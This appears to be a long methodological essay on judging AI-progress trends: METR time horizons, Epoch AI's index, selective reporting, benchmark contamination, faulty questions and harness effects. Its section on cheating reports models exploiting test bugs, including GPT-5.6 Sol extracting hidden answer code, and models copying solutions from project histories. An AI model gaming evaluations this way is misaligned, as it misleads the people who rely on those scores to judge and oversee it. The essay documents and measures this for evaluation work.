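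Early evidence supported the single jump. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that Opus 4.7 continued the old straight line, so whatever lifted Mythos had not sped up the Opus models. The commenter suggested that a company gets a one-time gain when it first trains a much larger model. Anthropic's early estimates were also unstable because they depended on very few data points. Moving the break in the trend from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one from 1.86 to 4.28.

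METR answers by pointing to the later internal models, whose scores kept rising faster than the old rate. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well, but only if the slope afterward is also 1.63 times as steep as before. When the slope changes ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the figure is 1.69. These are quick redrawings of a chart with wide error bars, and dprkay accepts that the pattern may be noise. They still suggest that the jump and the faster rate are compatible, and allowing for a jump lowers the estimated acceleration without removing it.

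The dates of the internal models matter for the same reason. dprkay notes that Model 2 and "Model 3 Early" have the same dates as public models, and infers that each internal model and its public counterpart are versions of the same underlying model. Their scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. If the inference is right, these data points provide less independent evidence of a trend than their number suggests.

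Globaia also reports a lower estimate from three writers at the publication Scheme. They think the real speed-up could be 1.2 to 1.5 times if the jump came from one bigger training run. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against that explanation, but the finding relies on internal data that outsiders don't have. Overall, the evidence favours a lasting increase in Anthropic's rate, by less than 1.9 times if part of the gain was a single jump.

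### Selective reporting

Even for released models, developers influence which results become public. They choose which benchmarks to report and, if they have tested several versions, which one to release. Companies also differ in how much they publish. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data in his critique of AI trend charts because Anthropic has not published real-world usage figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

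The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers had privately tested many variants there before choosing which to publish. Meta tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will average about two standard errors above their true level, an advantage that a developer testing only one model doesn't get.

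Singh and colleagues also found that developers received very different amounts of user data. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The site had also stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models, without officially listing most of them as retired. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though this doesn't change the counts.

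The site's operators disputed some of the figures and said the practice was fair because any developer could submit more models for testing. They also argued that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public can't use. This is reasonable for a guide to available products, but a researcher studying progress needs to know how many attempts came before each published score. The operators said they would change how the site chooses which models to show. New votes on a released model can correct a lucky first score over time, but the dataset will reflect the correction only if its compiler uses the later score instead of the launch-day score.

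### Checking for missing releases

An assessor can find most gaps by listing releases from the developers' own announcements and comparing that list with the dataset. A missing model that testers haven't reached yet will probably appear in a later edition, while a restricted or internal one may never appear. The date of the newest model in the file is also more informative than the download date. When comparing two publications from one organisation, an assessor also needs to check which models each one covers. For example, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so it can't confirm or refute a result that depends on Anthropic's internal ones.

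The assessor can then recalculate the trend with and without restricted models, unreleased models and scores that only the developer has produced. If some models have both a developer's score and an independent one, the typical difference between them gives a rough idea of how far to trust the developer's other scores. The assessor should also use one kind of date throughout, or give both dates for any model whose limited and general releases were months apart.

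Even when a missing model has no score, the assessor can work out how high it would have to score to matter. If a rate is calculated from the first and last records of a two-year series, a missing model from the same date as the last record would have to beat that record by 4 points to raise the rate by 2 points a year. In a six-month series, a lead of 1 point would have the same effect.

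## Choosing the benchmarks and tasks

How well AI seems to perform depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks, even within one company's research work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These agents would score about 74% on a test with 90% monitoring tasks and 10% code-writing tasks, and about 30% if those shares were reversed. If someone compiling trend data switched from the code-heavy test to the monitoring-heavy one between years, the score would more than double without any change in the agents.

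### Why a benchmark is not a random sample

Benchmark designers can't draw a random sample of everything people might want AI to do, because nobody has a list of it. In a note METR published in January 2026, a time-horizon author concedes that even the pool of tasks behind METR's own suite is "not super well-defined". In practice, designers pick tasks that are still hard for current models and that they can score and afford.

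Benchmarks leave out a great deal of ordinary work because their tasks must be scored. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. Witkin quotes METR's original paper as acknowledging that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. The paper also says that no task involves other autonomous agents and that few require careful use of a limited resource.

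Code and mathematics are easy to score automatically and to train on because a program can run the code or compare an answer with the known one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits recent gains in both fields to reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that led to a successful result. Benchmarks are therefore concentrated in the fields where this kind of training works best.

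Results on other tasks can be much lower. METR reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision than for software tasks. It also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the overall quality of the work, not just whether it passed an automatic check. Naam compares benchmark results with company data and finds that, at an 80% success rate, agents handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools). Time horizons projected from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the projected horizons would still be three or four times as long.

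Time horizons can be shorter in one domain than in another and still grow as fast. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains. Naam disputes this for real research work, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict, though four months is a short period.

Cost limits the number of tasks, especially long ones. In replies to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explains that the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The team had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people as they worked on tasks. Most timed attempts stopped at about eight hours, so METR had to estimate the length of many longer tasks.

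Such an estimate can be unreliable. The contributor describes having to recruit a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data lists the easy version of the resulting task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. When the contributor removed all estimated tasks, the trend barely changed, possibly because the models of the time failed most of them anyway. This result is less reassuring now that newer models solve some of the longest tasks in the suite.

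Difficulty also limits which tasks get into a benchmark. A METR author says that benchmark designers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. They rarely include tasks that AI will take ten years to learn, so scores on a new benchmark tend to start low and then rise steeply. If designers keep tasks because the current model failed them, some of those failures were bad luck, and the next model will score higher even if it is no better.

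Once a benchmark is saturated, people compiling trend data replace it with a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2 and also hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three collections: its HCAST tasks, 66 very short tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems on which experts get about eight hours. The short tasks let METR measure models from before 2023. An early METR chart that used only HCAST tasks and a few models was so uncertain that extending it by 12 months gave a time horizon anywhere between 30 minutes and two years.

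### METR's revision of January 2026

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 shows how changing the tasks can affect a trend. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and updated 53, for a total of 228. This left 102 tasks unchanged, or 45% of the new suite. The removed or updated tasks were generally confusing, had faulty scoring, or let a model earn credit without doing the work. All the added tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper.

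The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the error margins for the best models, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to 12. But five of the long tasks had measured human times, down from six. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the margins by 14%.

Of the 14 models that METR re-estimated, the table lists the seven for which its release note compares the two editions directly.

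| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision made progress since 2023 look faster but the latest step look smaller. GPT-5's time horizon is 26 times that of the first GPT-4 in the old edition and 61 times in the new one, while Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon falls from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times.

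In the same release, METR also switched its test software from its in-house Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software, and comparing these results separates the effect of the software from that of the tasks. The values are again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
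|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks and the old software, o3's time horizon is about 10 times GPT-4o's. The ratio rises to 13 if only the software changes and to 19 if only the tasks change. These values are too uncertain to show exactly how much each change contributed, but they are consistent with METR's judgement that the tasks and random noise account for most of the shifts and the software for a relatively small part.

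For models since 2023, the drop in the doubling time from 165 to 131 days, which METR calls 20% more rapid progress, means 26% more doublings per year:

old edition: 365 / 165.3 = 2.21 doublings a year

new edition: 365 / 130.8 = 2.79 doublings a year

The two trends cover slightly different models, because some were no longer available and METR skipped others that had been far behind the frontier when they came out. This seems to have mattered little. A line fitted to the same seven models, those in the first table, has a doubling time of 174 days with the old values and 138 with the new ones. METR's own figures show the same 21% drop.

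METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, and worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". METR adds that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR also explains, that interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites overlap substantially. Their estimates should therefore differ by less, so the interval makes the shift look more ordinary than it is.

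Some readers treated the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, calls the faster estimates of AI progress the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. An assessment that reported 165 days one year and 131 the next without mentioning the new tasks would present a change in measurement as an acceleration.

### Why the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same

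The doubling time for the full series stayed at 196 days partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Running these models on the new suite would have required major changes to the scaffold. METR warns that the two editions' growth rates over the whole period are not directly comparable. The new trend line also fits the data slightly less well, as one would expect if the later part of the series had become steeper while the early part stayed fixed.

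A rough calculation suggests that new values for the early models would not have changed the doubling time much. One doubling every 196 days gives 12.6 doublings between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the new tasks had halved GPT-2's time horizon, about as much as they lowered GPT-4's, there would have been 13.6 doublings in that period, or one about every 182 days. The real change would probably have been smaller, because GPT-2's time horizon is only seconds long and METR added no tasks that short.

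### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

A month before the revision, Shashwat Goel had criticised the old suite for having too few tasks where they mattered most. During 2025 the time horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to more than four, but only 14 tasks in the suite took people between one and four hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* refers readers to Goel's analysis but wrongly gives 14 as the size of the whole test. (The old suite's 14 tasks of eight hours or more are a different group.)

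With so few tasks, results depend partly on luck. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its result on 14 randomly chosen tasks will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Goel's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but on none of the six tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled down METR's fitted curve, which put the model's time horizon at just under an hour. Goel also noted that developers could train models on similar tasks, even inadvertently, because descriptions of the tasks are public.

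Goel also suspected that the steady exponential trend came almost automatically from the type of curve METR fits to each model's results. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves produce the same trend. Another commenter argued that the evidence for exponential growth included the earlier years of the series and similar trends in other datasets, as well as those few tasks.

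METR's author largely accepted the point about the number of tasks a month later. The author thought the original dataset was large enough for the long-run trend, but said the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was "now becoming a problem". The author added that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual values because the models' results are correlated.

The revision supports Goel's criticism for 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was in the disputed range, and the new edition raised it by 55%, or 0.63 of a doubling. That is only 5% of the doublings since 2019, but about a quarter of those between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart. A handful of tasks can therefore considerably change how fast progress appears in a single year while hardly affecting the six-year trend.

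The new tasks solved the shortage only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved some of the hardest tasks, and that the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, while the new edition had raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

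METR changed the mix of tasks again in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, the new mix includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks cover work that the older suite missed, but a trend that includes them measures something different from the 2025 chart.

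### How Epoch AI selects benchmarks for the ECI

The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines many benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed 59 benchmarks and reported scores for 264 models. Its figure of 41 benchmarks, on another page, is presumably from a different date. Epoch AI ran 13 of the 59 itself, took scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and took scores for the other 14 from developers' reports. The list counts FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, as four benchmarks because it includes two editions at each of two difficulty levels.

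Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Its list includes chess puzzles and a writing test as well as code and mathematics, so no single field determines the whole trend. This diversity also means that a model that excels in only one field may get a low score.

The index favors economically valuable work, so it includes benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which are closer to paid jobs than chess puzzles are. Developers have the strongest commercial reasons to improve their models at this kind of work, so the index may rise faster than a broader measure that also covered abilities few customers pay for.

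Unsaturated benchmarks are needed to tell the newest models apart, but they are often too hard for older models or too new to have been run on them. Epoch AI therefore added older tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU, with scores from developers' reports, to cover a wider range of difficulty, so the early part of the index probably relies more on scores that developers chose to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and it uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the problem. If older models' scores are still too high, the index understates later growth.

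Wide use matters because Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four scores. But developers also have more reason to optimise for a widely used benchmark, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some models whose developers have optimised for particular tests.

Every benchmark must also have a score between 0 and 1. This excludes WebDev Arena, which uses head-to-head comparisons to give models Elo-type ratings that have no maximum. Without such ratings, the index lacks a direct measure of which model's work people prefer, but it also avoids the private testing of many model variants that Singh and colleagues documented on Chatbot Arena.

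Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, adding a benchmark can slightly change a model's ECI even if the model's own results haven't changed. One of the 59 benchmarks is METR's time horizon, so the ECI is not a fully independent check on METR's trend. A single benchmark probably has little weight in the total, but anyone who uses the index to confirm METR's results should recalculate it without the time horizon benchmark.

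## Deciding which test scores are valid

A model's score can be wrong even on a well-chosen benchmark. The model may have seen the answers in training, the questions may be faulty, the model may have cheated, or the tester may have used settings that lowered its performance. A compiler who doubts a score can keep it, flag it, correct it, drop it or rerun the test. Errors matter for a trend when they affect newer and older models unequally.

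### Contamination

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly look for contamination in how a model behaves. One common test gives the model the first part of a benchmark question and checks whether it can write the rest. Anand tried this on seven open-weight models in *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026). As a control, Anand used 60 recent competition problems, half of which came out after all seven models and the rest after four of them. No model completed a control problem word for word when given 60% of it, but the models did so in 8.6% of cases when given 80%, because many of these problems end in a short, predictable request such as "Find m+n".

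The test also misses contamination. Two of the seven models descend from Qwen2.5-Math models, and earlier researchers had found that the larger parent could complete 54.6% of the math problems in MATH-500 from the first 60% of their text. Its descendant showed almost no such recall, though it may still benefit from what its parent learned. Anand therefore treats a clean result as weak evidence. According to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), no detection method is reliable across all types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

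Evidence of a leak is much stronger when a model writes out test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing. After answering, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, produced other questions from the same test, in order and with the official answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in one case copied a typo from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

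| Model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last, so a series that keeps only record scores would contain a different model. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. If the researchers caught every leak, its score without the leaks would be between 68.55 and 85.17. Dropping the leaked questions would be fairer to a model with few leaks, but it would leave only about six of HumanEval's 164 problems to score ERNIE on.

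Contamination makes a trend steeper if newer models are more contaminated than older ones, and some evidence suggests that they are. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of command-line tasks scored by hidden tests. In 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules that were not in its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in only 1. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model could guess some rules from general knowledge. But both models had the same opportunity to guess, so the difference suggests that the newer one had seen more of the tests.

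Researchers can also change familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. The gap between the two models shrank only from 8 points to 5.5, so this test gives more reason to doubt the scores themselves than the comparison between the models.

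### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty questions can interact. It contains 500 bug fixes from public Python projects. A model reads the description of a bug and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name.

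OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share is probably higher, since the 362 unaudited problems may also have flaws, including tests that accept wrong solutions.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case from little more than the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no contamination rate for each model, so someone compiling scores can't use the result to correct individual ones.

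A flawed test gives an advantage to a model that remembers the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes when the developers had added it. Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, while the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The rise is small enough that recall could explain all of it, but it need not, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

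OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI kept it, and it was still among the ECI's 59 benchmarks in September 2026. Both choices are defensible. Late scores are weak evidence of recent progress, but the earlier ones come from a period when models were improving quickly and, in OpenAI's view, the benchmark still gave a strong signal. A compiler could keep the earlier scores and flag the later ones.

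### METR's private-tasks-only check

If a benchmark has both public and private tasks, a compiler can recalculate the results without the public ones, as METR did in March 2026. In METR's current suite, 34 of the 228 tasks have public descriptions and solutions. These include all five remaining RE-Bench tasks and 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, a smaller share than the third that Witkin criticised in the original suite.

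METR found that excluding the public tasks changed most models' time horizons by 5–10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is 0.74 of a doubling, or about 97 days of progress at the doubling time of 131 days.

METR doubts that contamination caused the fall. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where the model has to optimise something such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks described in Anthropic's report on the model. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. METR suspects that the fall just shows how much a few tasks can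 influence a result.

This explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic, and Anand's results show that a simple memory check can easily miss contamination. Excluding RE-Bench also removes several of the suite's long tasks, so the recalculated value reflects a different mix of work as well as less exposure. An assessment that relies on Opus 4.6 should give both values, because the check can't establish which is more accurate.

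Some developers may have access even to private tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI discloses this, but an OpenAI model's score on that part is still weaker evidence than the same score from a company that has never seen the problems.

### Faulty questions

Reviewers usually find faulty questions by looking at answers the scoring program marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts these cases into mistakes by the model, correct answers the grader rejected, and defects in the question or its reference solution. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that only 12 of 250 supposedly wrong answers contained real physics errors. After the review, one leading model's score on the CritPt benchmark rose from about 32% to 94.4%. The higher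 figure covers only the 54 problems the reviewers kept and counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so it can't simply replace the old value in a trend series.

It takes less work to look for questions on which several models agree with each other but not with the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a comparison of 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions, far below the 6.49% error estimate that *Jais 3* (2026) cites for MMLU. A low count is expected because the method finds only one type of error, and only when models disagree with the key. Similarly, the method *Jais 3* uses to audit Arabic benchmarks can't detect a defect in a question that every model answers correctly.

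Checking only wrong answers finds more of the faults that lowered scores than of those that raised them. It can also make progress look faster than it was. If reviewers check only the questions the newest model got wrong, they will miss faulty questions that it got right and older models failed, and those undeserved failures will stay in the older models' scores. Reviewers can avoid this by including a random sample of questions, regardless of which models answered them correctly.

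### FrontierMath and the rescaling rule

FrontierMath shows how much an error estimate can change. The original estimate was 7–10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these are 42% of the original 350.

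backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, citing Epoch AI, reports that the new version raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is best, but the change still affects trends in percentage points. A series that switches from the old version to the new one without adjustment shows a jump in June 2026 that doesn't reflect any improvement in the models.

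Rerunning every model on the corrected version would solve this, but that isn't always possible. The ECI therefore combines two remedies. If a model has scores on both versions, only the new one counts. If it has only an old score, Epoch AI rescales it so that the highest score achievable on the sound problems becomes 100%:

rescaled score = original score / (1 − share of faulty problems)

Epoch AI uses an error rate of 40% for the old Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. A model that scored 48% on it would have an adjusted score of 48 / (1 − 0.40) = 80%. The adjusted score would be 53% with the original estimate of 10% errors, and 72% with an error rate of one third.

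The formula assumes that the model got no credit for any faulty problem. This is reasonable for FrontierMath, where a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the answer key. If the model had matched the key on a tenth of the faulty problems, those matches would account for 4 of its 48 points, and its score on the sound problems would be 44 / 0.60 = 73%. The assumption is more likely to fail on a multiple-choice test, where a model can pick the key's wrong answer by chance. Treating 80% as an estimate for the whole corrected set also assumes that the faulty problems, once repaired, are about as hard as the rest.

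Scaling up every score by the same factor makes a trend steeper in percentage points but doesn't change its ratios. For example, a rise from 12% to 48% (36 points) becomes a rise from 20% to 80% (60 points), but both are fourfold increases. Mixing rescaled and rerun scores is riskier, because if the rescaled scores are too high and belong mostly to older models, the trend will understate later progress.

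### Testing the rescaling assumption on SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same change for the center's public dashboard. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. In separate reviews of those tasks, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a group of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

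The best score at the time was 80.3%. With 30% of tasks broken, the rescaling formula gives 80.3 / 0.70 = 115%, which is impossible, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. This is partly because some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers saw as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, 24.7% would still be broken in other ways, and a model that failed all of these could score no more than 75.3%. The best model must therefore also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with unclear or misleading instructions, by inference from the surrounding code, by luck or from memory.

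The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, gives a lower estimate, that 15–24% of all tasks are unsolvable. At 15%, the rescaled score would be 94%, which is possible, but at 24% it would again exceed 100%. The formula applies only to unsolvable tasks, which are not the same as "broken" ones.

A compiler can still learn from the flawed scores by calculating the worst case. Over eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, a gain of 57 points. Even if the earlier model had failed every task that the engineers called broken and the later one had passed them all, those tasks would account for 34 points, and at least 23 would have come from the other tasks. Much of the measured progress on this benchmark could therefore be an artefact, but not all of it, unless contamination or copying also affected the sound tasks.

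Repairing flawed questions can introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes using language models to rewrite flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. These counts are rough because they came from an automatic checker. Dropping questions may also change a test's content and difficulty. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query tests in which corrections could change the ranking of methods. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) notes that tasks relying on live online services can become easier or harder after an audit.

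*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its contamination checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is particularly useful for studying a trend. If the slope is about the same on the subset and the full set, the faults probably matter little to the trend, however many there are.

### Cheating during the test

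A model can also get credit without doing the task. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

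METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules. The last column converts the differences into days of progress, using the doubling time of 131 days.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Progress above the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | – |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 347 days |
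| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | over 599 days |

The choice of rule shifts this model's result by more than a year and a half of progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares the values with Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours. Depending on the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was either slightly behind the leading model or far ahead of it.

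Counting cheating as failure is justified because the model didn't do what the task required. But it can underestimate ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures a different skill, finding weaknesses in a test. Discarding the runs where the model cheated is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, the remaining tasks are too easy and its score is too high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

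METR considers none of the three values robust. It believes the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a compiler who picks the 11.3-hour value because it fits the trend can't count it as further evidence for the trend.

The scoring rule matters even more when cheating rates differ between models, because it can determine whether a newer model appears better or worse than its predecessor. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its successor never cheats and solves 60. If cheating counts as failure, the score rises from 50% to 60%. If it counts as success, the score falls from 70% to 60%. Discarding the cheating runs also produces a fall, from 62.5% to 60%.

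Real differences can be larger than in this example. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on 25 scenarios that the company Gray Swan used to test for cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios were designed to reveal cheating, so these rates may not apply to ordinary benchmarks. But they suggest that a strict rule would lower some developers' scores far more than others', and that a developer could raise its scores under that rule by making its models more honest.

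Testers can rerun the tasks after closing the loophole, which also removes the need to guess what the model would have done. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after discovering that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hiding the histories and testing again would have taken more work but kept the series going. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so rerunning only the newest models under stricter instructions introduces another difference between them and the older ones.

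### Test conditions

Even a valid, honest result depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model on the same day. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can continue from its earlier work.

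| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score is 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, it scores 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Extra spending does not explain the gap, because the 99.9% result cost $18,817 and the 62.7% result cost $26,098.

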